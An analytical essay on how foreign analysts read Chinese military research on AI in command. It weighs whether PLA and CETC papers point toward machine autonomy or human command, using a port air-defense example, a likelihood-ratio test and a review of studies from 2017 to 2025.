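# How Western analysts read Chinese research on AI in military command

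## The Chinese papers, their authors and the two ways of reading them

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is bringing artificial intelligence into its weapons, supply system and command posts. Officers, military universities and state defense companies publish a good deal about this work in technical journals and the military press. Analysts abroad read these publications because many of the key documents are secret, but they disagree about what the publications show. Some see a push to let machines make combat decisions at speeds no person can match. Others answer that Chinese authors keep writing that the commander decides, and that the Communist Party does not want to loosen its hold on the army. These analysts are usually called Western, although several of them work in Japan.

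### Intelligentization

The PLA's word for the whole effort is intelligentization. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the American research organization RAND explain it as the last of three steps that Xi Jinping, the Party leader, named in 2020. Mechanization means modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization means linking those weapons and drawing digital data from them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage the vast amounts of data that result, to automate weapons and to speed up decisions.

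The PLA was developing command systems long before it took up AI. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, traces its command information systems, the networks and software through which commanders receive information and give orders, to a pilot project that Premier Zhou Enlai approved for the missile force in 1973. For decades the systems were separate and shared little across the services, until a push for common standards in the early 2000s led to a joint platform. AI entered the discussion in 2016, after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat leading players of the board game Go. That year the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, the Party body under Xi that commands the PLA, called for AI in the joint command system. A 2017 national AI plan listed support for command decisions among its aims.

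Much of what engineers publish would therefore make sense as ordinary improvements to systems that commanders already use. This is one reason two careful readers can interpret the same paper in opposite ways.

### One air-defense engagement

Suppose an air-defense brigade guards a port. Its radars pick up twenty objects coming in from the sea: a few crewed aircraft, a larger number of drones and some decoys. The commander has about two minutes to respond.

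The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Here the radar finds an object, operators or software classify it, track it and assign a missile battery to it, the battery fires, and the radar shows whether the object is still there. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) describes the same two minutes from the decision-maker's side. The commander looks, makes sense of the picture, chooses, acts, and starts again with what is left, while the attackers go through their own loop and each side tries to finish first.

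Decision-support software sorts information, makes predictions or proposes options, and a person makes the choice. In the brigade it might rank the twenty objects by threat, mark seven as probable decoys and propose a battery for each of the other thirteen. Chinese researchers work on most of these steps. Wang and colleagues list papers on spotting radar jamming, recognizing types of aircraft group and fire planning. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University worked on predicting what an unmanned aircraft is meant to do, which helps a unit avoid wasting missiles on decoys.

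Control is a separate matter, because the same threat-ranking software could be used under any of three arrangements. With a person in the loop, the system fires a missile only after an officer approves the shot. With a person on the loop, the system fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, the officer switches the system on and takes no further part.

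Gao and Chen, of a real air-defense brigade in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, described in 2025 how such a fight might run. In the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, Gao and Chen propose that headquarters issue a live target list instead of fixing in advance which weapon takes which target. A "decision-support system" would then compare what each weapon could do, assign the tasks "autonomously", link up the firing units, and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain". They were writing about strikes in general, but the scheme also fits the port. Their wording is awkward for both camps because they use the term for software that helps a person choose, but describe software that does the choosing. They also don't mention in that passage when, if ever, an officer approves the list.

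### Who writes, and with what authority

Engineers at state defense companies write many of the technical papers. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) builds much of the PLA's command electronics, and its 28th Research Institute in Nanjing works on command systems. Staff at the institute publish on subjects such as large language models in military operations. Some companies also run journals. The 716 Institute of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation sponsors a bimonthly on fire control and command systems, according to the periodicals catalog Oriprobe. A "defense-industry paper" can therefore be an article by company staff or one published in a company's journal, where the author may well be a uniformed professor.

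Military universities are the other large source. The National University of Defense Technology does AI research, including a wargaming program called War Skull, and the National Defense University teaches senior officers. Researchers from different institutions often write papers together. Kania cites a 2024 paper on command by teams of language-model agents. Its five authors include staff from both universities and the Army Engineering University.

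Officers and military scholars also write opinion pieces for PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Wang and colleagues found one or two pieces a month on AI and the kill chain between January 2024 and July 2025, whose authors ranged from brigade staff to a major general.

These texts differ greatly in authority. Wirth's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025) ranks the Party leader's military theory first, then the Commission's strategic guidelines and strategy, then the operational concepts developed by research institutes, chiefly the Academy of Military Science. Published texts rank in roughly the same order.

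Xi's speeches and reports rank highest. At the Party congress in October 2022, he called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Formal documents such as defense white papers and five-year plans come next. Wirth notes that the 2019 white paper described intelligentized warfare as only on the horizon. The five-year plan outline of March 2026 goes further, referring to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to an intelligentized military system, which Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, counts among the items new to such plans under Xi.

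The strategy textbooks rank below these documents. Mattis (2015), in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, uses one of them to show why authorship matters. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments. Two colonels wrote *Unrestricted Warfare*, which some foreign analysts prefer to cite, as individuals, and Mattis argues that anyone who relies on it learns little about how the PLA has decided to fight. Researchers at the US Air Force's Air University call the textbook series valuable but "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking".

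PLA Daily is harder to classify. Nothing appears in it without institutional authorization, as Lim (2026) points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. A view that its editors print year after year is therefore one the institution is willing to support publicly. Lim, who teaches at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, adds that readers cannot learn from the newspaper what officers privately believe. A single article by a brigade officer is weaker evidence of the institution's position, because passing the censors does not make it policy. Wang and colleagues expect press articles to follow the Party's positions more closely than academic papers do, and to leave out inconvenient weaknesses.

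Journal articles by individual officers and engineers come last. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that officers who theorize grandly in print often speak only for themselves, a caution that applies to these articles. The PLA's Regulations on Military Theory Work, in force since March 2026, tighten how it commissions, inspects and evaluates research. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, connects the regulations with similar criticism in PLA Daily of "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration". Papers from before 2026 were written under the earlier, looser system.

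This ranking does not include purchasing requests, which have no doctrinal authority but show what PLA units are trying to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET at Georgetown University, examines thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

Much of the trouble arises because the Chinese sources with the most authority give the least detail. Xi can bind the whole force, but when he speaks of intelligent forces he does not tell a brigade who approves a shot. An engineer may specify this in a paper, but the force does not have to follow it.

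All these authors are subject to the Party's "absolute leadership" of the armed forces. This means that the PLA is the Party's army, not the Chinese state's, and answers to the Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi, has authority over all major decisions. Political officers and Party committees extend that control down to the smallest units.

### The two readings

Those who hold the autonomy reading argue that war is becoming too fast for staffs to follow and that Chinese authors know it. These authors write about shorter OODA loops, swarms that divide targets among themselves, and software that assigns fires. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, from the American research center CNA, reports that Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the entire loop, and that some expect it to favor whoever moves first. An army that believes this has a strong reason to remove the slowest step, which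 is often the officer. Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger* reports that the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command concludes that Chinese efforts aim to reduce human involvement in decisions. Hope's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* quotes an article of December 4, 2025, in the official PLA Daily, in which military scholars wrote that decision-making is "even evolving toward a 'human-out-of-the-loop' model". On this view, the reassurances about commanders describe what the technology can do today and will lapse as it improves.

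That position is coherent, but its holders must show that the research aims at machines that choose, since machines that only sort information and propose options are compatible with almost any policy. They must also show that autonomy in fast weapons carries over to command posts, and that people with real authority over the PLA want this or will at least accept it.

The human-command reading starts from a position that, according to Lim, PLA Daily has printed for years: AI may process data and draft and screen options, but only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Commanders may give a weapon limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. Lim thinks Xi's own policies work against this position. The Party also has a reason to support it, because it refuses to share control of the army with the state and so has little reason to share it with software. On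 this reading, the fast algorithms in an engineering journal look like better tools for the human commander.

Analysts who read the papers this way must show that designers and units follow "the commander decides" as a rule, and that it is more than a phrase editors expect. They must also show that the commander has a real choice. An officer with forty seconds to approve thirteen proposals is in the loop by definition, but it is hard to say that he decides anything.

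Some analysts fit neither camp. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida (2022), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, finds that some PLA authors expect AI to command and make decisions alongside human officers, each making up for what the other lacks. Kania judges the PLA's discussion of human control "relatively pragmatic" compared with that of the US and NATO militaries. PLA writers sought whatever would work in battle and did not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement, though PLA leaders have tended to recognize that the human element matters.

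### Three questions and a test

Analysts in this dispute often merge three questions: what engineers are building, who the PLA wants to make the decision, and at which level that decision falls.

Engineers can build a program that ranks threats to a port and assigns batteries to them. Orders and regulations determine whether an officer must approve those assignments, and the code may run equally well either way. The answer may also depend on the level of command. A gun that stops a missile three seconds away has to fire by itself once somebody has switched it on. A battalion commander allocating launchers may have minutes to decide. The theater command has longer to decide whether to strike the airfields that the attacking aircraft came from, and the national leadership may have days to decide whether to go to war. The autonomy reading could therefore be right about the gun and the human-command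 reading right about the leadership.

The levels overlap, however. Wirth observes that the PLA's concept of joint operations makes the classic division into strategic, operational and tactical levels irrelevant, and an automatic shot at a crewed aircraft could become a matter for the national leadership within the hour. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, find that the PLA expects future war to place mounting demands on human decision-makers. An army can meet those demands with software, but it can also adopt mission command, which means trusting junior officers to decide more for themselves.

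A simple test helps in weighing the texts. A text favors one reading only if it would be less likely to appear were the other reading true. With A for the autonomy reading and H for the human-command reading, the quantity that matters is

P(text | A) / P(text | H),

the chance that the text would appear if A were true, divided by the chance that it would appear if H were true. A ratio well above 1 supports the autonomy reading and a ratio well below 1 supports human command. Near 1 the text supports neither, however striking its language.

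An army that wants machines to decide would fund research on assigning missiles to targets in half the time, and so would an army whose commanders want a good list of assignments sooner. A paper on that subject is therefore about equally likely under either reading. That makes the likelihood ratio about 1, and a hundred such papers leave it there, because 1 multiplied by itself a hundred times is still 1. An official specification for brigade command software with no approval step would be strong evidence that the army wants machines to decide, since an army serious about human command would be unlikely to issue it. A regulation that forbade a battery to fire without an officer's approval, even after it had lost contact with headquarters, would be equally strong evidence that the army wants humans to decide.

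The ratio also depends on what an author is free to publish. An engineer has little reason to discuss command authority under either reading, so his silence on it is almost no evidence for either. Lim applies the same caution to PLA Daily. He takes the newspaper's silence on a subject as evidence of what the institution permits itself to say, which doesn't establish whether its officers have noticed the problem.

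## What papers from CETC's command-systems institute say about machines and commanders

Engineers may have little reason to discuss command authority, but when they describe a working system, they have to say what its operator does. *Strategic Enhancement of C-UAS through Advanced Human-Computer Collaborative Command and Control Mechanism* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on counter-unmanned aircraft systems (C-UAS), or defense against drones, specifies the operator's role down to the second. Co-author Dong Xiaozhang is affiliated with CETC's 28th Research Institute, which the paper lists under its other name, the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Engineering.

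Only one of the five authors, Dong, is from the institute. Three work at the School of Design of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and one at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, so most of them study how people use computers. They write about terrorist attacks, critical infrastructure and the defense of cities as well as future battlefields, and they don't name a PLA unit as the user.

### From sensor to weapon

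The problem resembles the one at the port. Small drones are easy to miss or to mistake for birds and kites, swarms overload the defenses, and operators have little time to respond and get tired. Zhao and colleagues recommend more automation and "unattended operation capabilities" to address the fatigue.

Their system follows the OODA loop. In the first step, radar, cameras, and infrared, electronic and acoustic sensors cue one another. Software discards odd readings and merges the rest using a Kalman filter, which estimates a moving object's position by weighing its predicted path against each new reading. In the second step, an image-recognition program identifies the drone, and a neural network uses its flight path to predict what it will do. The software produces the drone's location, type and threat level. Operators check these results and resolve ambiguous cases.

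The third step produces a plan. Here the software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each and comes to prefer the ones that score well:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, s is the situation, a is an action such as jamming, and Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of how well the action will turn out. R(s, a) is the immediate score. The max term is the value of the best action a′ in the situation s′ that follows, γ sets the weight given to later results, and α sets how far each new result moves the estimate. If jammed drones usually fall, the estimate for jamming goes up. A second program, a random forest, then evaluates the plans. Each of its many decision trees votes for an option, and the program selects the one with the most votes.

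In the last step the software divides the winning plan into tasks and finds a weapon for each at the lowest total cost:

minimize Σ c_ij x_ij, with Σ_i x_ij = 1 for every task j

Here c_ij is the cost of assigning task j to weapon i, and x_ij is 1 if that weapon gets the task and 0 otherwise. Suppose the port has a jammer and a laser, and two drones are approaching. For the jammer, c_ij is 1 for the first drone and 2 for the second. For the laser, the values are 4 and 3. The formula assigns both drones to the jammer, for a total of 3, because it doesn't limit how many tasks one weapon can take. If the jammer could handle only one drone, the best assignment would be to jam the first and use the laser on the second, for a total of 4. Zhao and colleagues put capacity limits in a separate formula and don't explain how the two relate.

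They don't define the score R either, which is a more serious gap. R determines what counts as a successful plan, for example whether saving an expensive interceptor matters more than making sure that no drone gets through. Whoever sets R therefore strongly influences which plans the commander sees.

### Two final decisions

Zhao and colleagues use "final decision" in two senses. They write that in the third step "the human commander is responsible for the final decision", but shortly afterwards they use "final decision output" for the result of a vote among the trees. The formulas feed this output directly into the assignment of weapons and contain no term for the commander. In the prose, the commander picks an option before the weapons receive their orders, but the formulas would still work without that step.

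Analysts can accurately quote the paper in support of either reading. For the autonomy reading, they can cite the introduction, which calls human-centered command inadequate and describes "the system taking over decision-making duties from the users". A later passage about "returning decision-making responsibility to humans to ensure system safety" supports the human-command reading.

Zhao and colleagues describe the last step in a sentence that could support either reading. They write that the system "can automatically control devices like electronic jamming systems or high-power laser systems", while people keep "control over critical actions". They don't specify which actions are critical. If firing the laser is one, an officer approves each shot, but if only launching a missile counts, the jammer and the laser can run by themselves.

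The line about taking over decisions is weak evidence for any claim about Chinese command. It is ungrammatical in English, and it explains a slogan, "strong decision-making, weak control", for which Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on interface design. The slogan could mean that operators should spend less effort on the controls and more on deciding, which is nearly the opposite of handing the decisions to a machine.

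The researchers give system safety as their reason for keeping a human choice, and don't mention the Party, military law or an officer's responsibilities. Analysts in the autonomy camp can therefore accept the passage as accurate for 2024 and still expect it to stop being true as the software improves.

### Four seconds

The field tests are more informative than the wording. Zhao and colleagues connected their software to real sensors and weapons and flew drones against it in three exercises. The first used two drones at close range, and the second used twelve from three directions. The third used three drones of different types, which steered by their own motion sensors. The defenders had jammers, false satellite-navigation signals, lasers, small missiles and interceptor drones. They stopped all 17 flights, taking a total of 42 seconds in the first exercise, 131 in the second and 211 in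 the third.

Zhao and colleagues list what the system and the commander each did in what appears, from the timings, to be the third exercise. For the first 22 seconds the sensors searched while the commander monitored them. Over the next 5 seconds the software identified the target and he reviewed the result. Between 27 and 31 seconds the software generated plans and recommended one, and the commander selected a plan. From then until 89 seconds the system issued the orders and controlled the weapons while he monitored and confirmed. When more drones appeared, the decision took 10 seconds. At 173 seconds he intervened manually and decided again, which took another 8 seconds.

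The commander's first choice therefore took at most four seconds, including the time the software needed to produce its plans. In the first exercise, the decision took two seconds. That is long enough to click on a recommendation, and perhaps to notice that something is badly wrong with it, but not to compare several plans.

The commander is in the loop when he selects the plan. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether a weapon then waits for him to confirm, which would keep him in the loop, or fires without his confirmation, which would leave him only on the loop.

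The best sign that the commander played a real part is his intervention at 173 seconds, when he overrode a plan already under way. One of the plans was also adjusted during the second exercise, though it is unclear whether by a person or the system. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the commander rejected the first recommendation, and they didn't compare the results with those of an unattended system or a crew working without recommendations. A commander who nearly always accepted the top option could have achieved the same seventeen interceptions. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For the first exercise, the results table gives an initial detection distance of 2.85 kilometers and a total time of 42 seconds, while the text gives a distance of 1.85 kilometers and says the target fell within 35 seconds.

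The approval step is weak evidence for the human-command reading, because designers who meant to remove the officer would not need to build him a screen. But researchers at a school of design specialize in screens and would probably write about them whatever the PLA wanted. The likelihood ratio for this paper is therefore 1 or only slightly below it, and it applies to close-range drone defense, where the argument for automation is strongest.

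### A copy of the command post

Most work on command software concerns planning, not shooting. In *Research on digital twin for command and control system*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a digital twin of a command system, which is a software model that receives data from the real system and predicts how it will behave. Engineers already make digital twins of aircraft and factories. Chen and colleagues explain in their abstract that a command system is harder to copy because it consists mainly of software and has people working inside it.

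The digital twin that Chen and colleagues describe would have to model the software, the communication links and "command behavior", so it would imitate the commander too. They list three uses: planning a system, developing it and employing it in combat. A staff could use such a twin to try out a plan before the commander approves it. If its model of the commander became good enough, the twin might also supply a decision when the real commander was too slow. In their abstract, they don't choose between these uses. They offer a maturity scale and a list of technologies as a reference for builders, and report no finished system or test.

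The abstract refers to the human role with the phrase *ren de zhuguan nengdongxing*, literally people's "subjective initiative". Kania notes that the PLA uses the same term when it wants frontline commanders to act on their own judgment. Chen and colleagues list it as a modeling problem, along with the reliability of the twin and the difficulty of keeping it in step with the real system. People's initiative is hard to put into software, but that is a separate question from whether it should override the software. A reader searching Chinese papers for signs of human command would count the phrase as one, though the same abstract also names "intelligent cognitive decision-making" as a key technology.

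Chen, Lu and the corresponding author, Zheng Shaoqiu, probably work for CETC's 28th Research Institute in Nanjing. Another 2025 paper gives Zheng a CETC email address and the same affiliation as Chen and Lu, which ties all three to the company. Their subject suggests the Nanjing institute, but the email address doesn't show which CETC institute they work for.

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) review six families of methods for analyzing and selecting targets. This work comes near the start of the kill chain, when planners decide which radar, bridge or headquarters is worth striking. Their abstract opens with the familiar argument that the battlefield changes constantly, now extends into information and society, and has too many connected targets for the older methods. They recommend linking targets to missions according to what each side can do, scoring missions numerically, and using simulation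 to check how targets depend on one another. They don't mention a commander, an approval or an autonomous choice in the abstract. The ratio here is about 1, as it is for research on assigning missiles faster.

### Language models

Sun Xuyun and Yao Wei, whom Kania places at the 28th Research Institute, have the clearest affiliation. Their 2024 paper, whose title she translates as "Exploration of Large Model Technology Application for Intelligentized Operations", appeared in *Command Information Systems and Technology*, a journal that RAND's review of Chinese research includes. Kania cites it as an example of the PLA's interest in military language models, which might make each part of the OODA loop more efficient. The title and citation show that the institute's staff are working on the subject, but not who would choose the action, so an analyst who counted the paper for either camp on that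 basis would be guessing.

In *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how a headquarters might use a large language model to turn intelligence reports into uniform records of events, map the links between people, units and places, draft plans, and pick out the details staff need for a situation map. Staff officers mostly write plans by hand, and Qiu and colleagues know of no earlier model that could handle such loosely structured problems. Their model can quickly produce several draft plans, but they warn that the drafts may contain invented facts and that units could carry them out only to a limited extent.

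In a sample exchange, a user asks the model how a decision is made in combat. The answer lists five steps, from analyzing the opponent to carrying out the decision, and the commander performs each one. This is a textbook description of command, and it doesn't restrict what engineers may later connect the model to. The warning about plans that units can't execute is better evidence, because authors have little to gain from admitting this problem. It suggests that a person has to check the output in this kind of work, at least for now.

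The table sets out the CETC papers side by side.

| Paper and link to the institute | System and what it does | Who chooses the action | Built or tested | Words on the human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: one of five authors at the Nanjing institute | Drone defense: merges sensor data, identifies and predicts, recommends plans, assigns and controls weapons | The commander selects a plan; the system then issues the orders | Yes: three field exercises, 17 flights | "responsible for the final decision" |
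| Chen and colleagues: CETC, probably the Nanjing institute | Digital twin of a command system: models software, links and command behavior | The abstract leaves this open | None in the abstract | "subjective initiative", as a modeling problem |
| Zheng and colleagues: several of the same authors | Review of methods for analyzing and selecting targets | The abstract leaves this open | A review; no test in the abstract | None in the abstract |
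| Sun and Yao, cited by Kania: both at the 28th Research Institute | Language models for intelligentized operations | Title and citation leave this open | Title and citation mention no test | None in the title |

### Which decisions go to the machine

None of the four entries contains a general rule for dividing decisions between people and software. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review by Li, Wang and colleagues from October 2025, attempts one and covers military, medical and driving applications. Its funders were China's national science foundation, a postdoctoral fund, Henan Province and a defense-industry innovation center for ocean technology. The innovation center's support shows some military interest, but this funding does not make the review a statement of CETC's or the PLA's views.

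Li and colleagues divide decisions between people and machines mainly by how uncertain the task is. They argue that people should lead when uncertainty is high and the problem is open-ended, and that machines should lead when uncertainty is lower and software can run the process with a built-in model of human thinking. When each is good at something the other does badly, they should share the decision as equals.

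The examples are all civilian. Those for human-led decisions are scheduling a flexible car-production line and choosing the order in which to repair equipment on a power grid. Examples of machine-led decisions include timing traffic lights, self-driving and emergency braking. Those for shared decisions are search and rescue by several robots, medical diagnosis and scheduling on-demand buses.

A PLA engineer could cite the review to support either a machine-led or a human-led design for the air-defense brigade at the port. In a second classification, Li and colleagues name resource allocation as a typical job for a machine with a person assisting, and assigning thirteen batteries to thirteen targets is resource allocation. But the attackers are sending decoys and trying to be unpredictable, which makes the task uncertain and, under the scheme, a job for people. Li and colleagues are clearer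 about strategic decisions, which they assign to people, with machines in a supporting role.

Li and colleagues define a person "on the loop" as someone who has the same authority to decide as the machine and can step in when it meets a task beyond its abilities. This gives the person more authority than the usual military definition does, so a translator who keeps the phrase but applies the usual definition would make the Chinese text sound more favorable to autonomy than it is. They define "in the loop" more conventionally, as a person making the final decision and bearing responsibility for it.

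They also hold that these combined systems cannot yet work independently where safety is critical, because trust between people and machines is imperfect and ethical limits remain. Yet they put emergency braking on the machine-led list, which seems inconsistent. Presumably they let the machine lead when a person can't react in time, as with the gun that stops an incoming missile.

Li and colleagues use eight Western systems as military examples, including Palantir's Gotham and the US Navy's Aegis. They write that Aegis automatically detects, tracks and destroys aircraft, missiles and ships, and also gives commanders efficient decision support. Foreign readers find this combination of automatic action and help for the commander puzzling in Chinese papers, but here it appears in a Chinese account of an American system. It may simply be how engineers describe a weapon with several modes.

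### CETC's products in public

CETC's product descriptions are shorter and vaguer than its engineers' papers. In January 2018 the 28th Research Institute and Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reportedly set up an Intelligent Command and Control Technologies Joint Laboratory. Kania reports that it was meant to bring big data, AI and cloud computing into command information systems. This continued the PLA's years-long program of gradual improvement, now with a commercial partner. The announcement, as she describes it, left open how much the software would decide.

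At the Zhuhai Airshow later that year, CETC displayed an "intelligentized operations mission system" that could reportedly learn independently and sum up combat experience. A program can learn from every exercise without being autonomous, if a person still makes the choices. The drone-defense software of Zhao and colleagues works similarly, adjusting its recommendations according to the operator's feedback and the results.

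In a 2023 interview, Lan Yushi, a CETC chief scientist, compared command information systems to a smart "brain" that multiplies a force's effectiveness. As Kania presents the remark, Lan was explaining why such systems matter and need constant innovation, and a chief scientist has reason to make his company's product sound important. The autonomy camp could still cite the comparison, because a brain makes decisions.

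At the 2024 airshow, the 28th Research Institute presented a "multi-domain joint combat command and control system". According to the description Kania cites, it combines and processes reconnaissance data and gives commanders intelligent, effective assistance. That year CETC also showed Boundless 2.0, a system that merges intelligence from several sources so that units can respond faster to targets that soon move.

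The phrases "learning independently" from 2018 and "assistance" from 2024 describe different products and come from press coverage of a trade fair, so the change in wording is not good evidence of a retreat. "Assistance" is also a broad term that covers even the drone-defense software, which gives its commander a recommendation and at most four seconds to accept it. Kania adds that CETC and its competitors have almost certainly developed and tested more than they show in public.

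At the same airshow, Norinco, a state-owned competitor that makes weapons for ground forces, showed a video of its Intelligent Precision Strike System in a PLA exercise. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes how the system sent out drones, built a model of the battlefield from their data, tracked targets, drew up strike plans, passed firing data to the units and carried out follow-up strikes. According to the video, the system did almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire.

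Defense One treats the system as an example of how the PLA's autonomous capabilities make it less clear where human oversight ends and machine execution begins. Someone who holds the human-command reading would point out that Norinco reserves the order to shoot for a human, just as they would expect. That exception is some evidence for their reading, since a company whose customer wanted machines to fire by themselves would have had less reason to advertise it. But the source is a sales video, and it leaves out how long the officer has to give the order and what he can see when he gives it.

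## The argument from speed in outside analysis, 2017 to 2025

In Norinco's video, an officer gives the order to fire. Some foreign analysts doubt that any army can keep that decision with an officer for long, because machines will fight faster than an officer can think. The best-known version of this argument is in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania's account of the PLA has changed since then.

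### The singularity

Kania drew on Chinese press reports, government plans, journal articles and patents. She wrote that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", when the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", though they would keep ultimate authority. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, administered and commanded.

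The notes to this passage lead to a single article, which Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published on the PLA's news website in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One scholar's article is weak evidence of a trend in PLA thinking. Chen, as Kania summarizes him, also keeps a person in command. The phrase "out of the loop" comes from Kania's own assessment, where she suggests that the PLA could be less averse to removing people to gain an advantage, and that some in the PLA recognize that future war could require it.

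She qualified this heavily. In a footnote, she wrote that the PLA probably had no consensus on the point and that its culture and organization might work against removing people, though she found it notable that PLA thinkers discussed the idea openly. The PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy, and she called her analysis "somewhat speculative". She thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy early.

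Other Chinese authors in the report have different views. Kania cites a July 2016 article in *China Military Science* by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya for the idea that the need to think faster could make armies rely more on AI for decisions. A defense-industry expert looked forward to an "OODA 3.0" made possible by AI. But Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and far more senior than Chen, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

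PLA engineers had meanwhile applied the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop to drones. Kania found it in a 2010 paper on drone control and in a 2016 patent from the National University of Defense Technology for having one operator run several drones at once. One person can't steer six aircraft by hand, so putting the operator on the loop saves staff as well as time.

### Kania's view by 2025

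Iida counts Kania's 2017 report and her June 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, among the pioneering studies of the subject. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) reported that weapons Chinese companies described as autonomous or intelligentized had so far built on existing strengths in drones and missiles. This looks more like gradual development than a sudden shift to machine command.

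Kania's June 2025 paper, *Command Confrontation*, does not use the word "singularity". She still reports that Chinese experts expect operations to speed up. In 2017 she concluded that faster combat might push people out of individual decisions, but in this paper she presents it as a reason to combine human and machine intelligence more closely.

In the 2025 paper, Kania also judged that the PLA was "relatively pragmatic" about human control. Both camps can use this judgment, since a pragmatic army would keep or drop human approval depending on which won battles. She also wrote that PLA leaders tend to recognize the human element, but her example was Liu Guozhi's remark about hybrid intelligence, which she had already cited in 2017. The paper therefore adds little evidence about what senior leaders think, though it gives the old evidence more weight.

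It does add evidence of caution among PLA writers. In a January 2022 PLA Daily article, Nie Xiaoli and Wang Zhe warned of a "cocoon" effect, in which learning algorithms show a commander more and more of the same kind of information until his picture of the battle is wrong. PLA wargaming experts also recognize that a real battlefield is far more complex and uncertain than a game. Kania still expects that intelligent weapons could operate autonomously, and she cites work on language models for command, including the paper from CETC's 28th Research Institute.

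The two documents had different purposes, which may explain part of the shift. The 2017 report surveyed military AI as a whole and advised the US government on how to compete. The 2025 paper is much shorter, belongs to a project on NATO's digital capabilities, and deals mostly with command systems, a topic that naturally involves how staff and software work together.

### The debate in PLA Daily

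Three other studies from these years cover a wider range of Chinese authors, who mostly agree about speed. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese military writers see decision-making as the bottleneck in the OODA loop. Some of the Chinese authors in CNA's 2021 study expect AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds, and one calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war.

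Chinese writers disagree about what this means for the commander. Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, writes that the Chinese military "is not a hive mind", and that outsiders must distinguish the leadership's guidance from one side of a debate. Several of the writers he cites insist that people keep the dominant role. CNA found that most of the writers it reviewed would also keep people in command, but allow looser control of machines in combat. A minority expected machines to replace people eventually.

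These two camps overlap. CNA cites one article by Li Minghai of the National Defense University both for the view that machines can't replace human ingenuity and for the prediction that they will take people out of the loop. In Iida's fuller summary of the article, Li expected people to make the high-level decisions that need some artistry while machines handled the computation. He thought neural networks might later make strategic decisions without human involvement if they advanced far enough. An analyst could therefore put Li in either camp, depending on whether the question is about the near or distant future.

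CNA is the most open of the three about its method. It searched six Party, state and PLA outlets for articles mentioning "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", published between the day in October 2017 when Xi called for faster intelligentization and December 1, 2020. It found 52 articles, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily. Human-machine teaming came up in 34. CNA gives no count for the majority and minority views on replacing commanders, so readers can't tell how large the majority was. It warns that press articles may not reflect the technology the PLA is developing.

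Dahm names nine articles but doesn't explain how he chose them. He calls such commentary "far from authoritative guidance", though it has the military's tacit endorsement, and then describes the recent articles as authoritative. Iida, whose paper first appeared in Japanese in 2020, also relies largely on PLA Daily and doesn't say how many articles he used. He found no consensus among Chinese authors on how people and AI should divide decisions, or on what to call the arrangement, for which he lists three terms.

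The studies also share sources. All three use a January 2020 article in which Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei say that people will remain central in intelligentized warfare. Li's article is in both CNA's sample and Iida's notes. The three studies' agreement that Chinese authors mostly keep people in charge should therefore count for less than three independent findings, because it rests partly on the same few PLA Daily articles.

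### Twenty minutes and four

The argument from speed has three premises: AI shortens every step of a decision except human approval, approval then becomes the main delay, and competition with an enemy facing the same delay pushes commanders to stop requiring approval.

The figures below are invented, but they show why the argument persuades people.

| Step | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
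| Working out options | 13 minutes | 1 minute |
| Human approval | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Approval as a share of the total | 10% | 50% |

The officer is no slower than before, yet his share of the time has grown fivefold. In general, if approval takes h minutes and the other steps take m, then

approval's share = h / (h + m),

which approaches 100 percent as m shrinks toward zero. Before AI, a commander who skipped approval saved a tenth of the cycle. With AI he would cut it in half. Faster software can't solve this, because a two-minute approval keeps the whole cycle above two minutes however good the software becomes.

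### Whether approval is the delay

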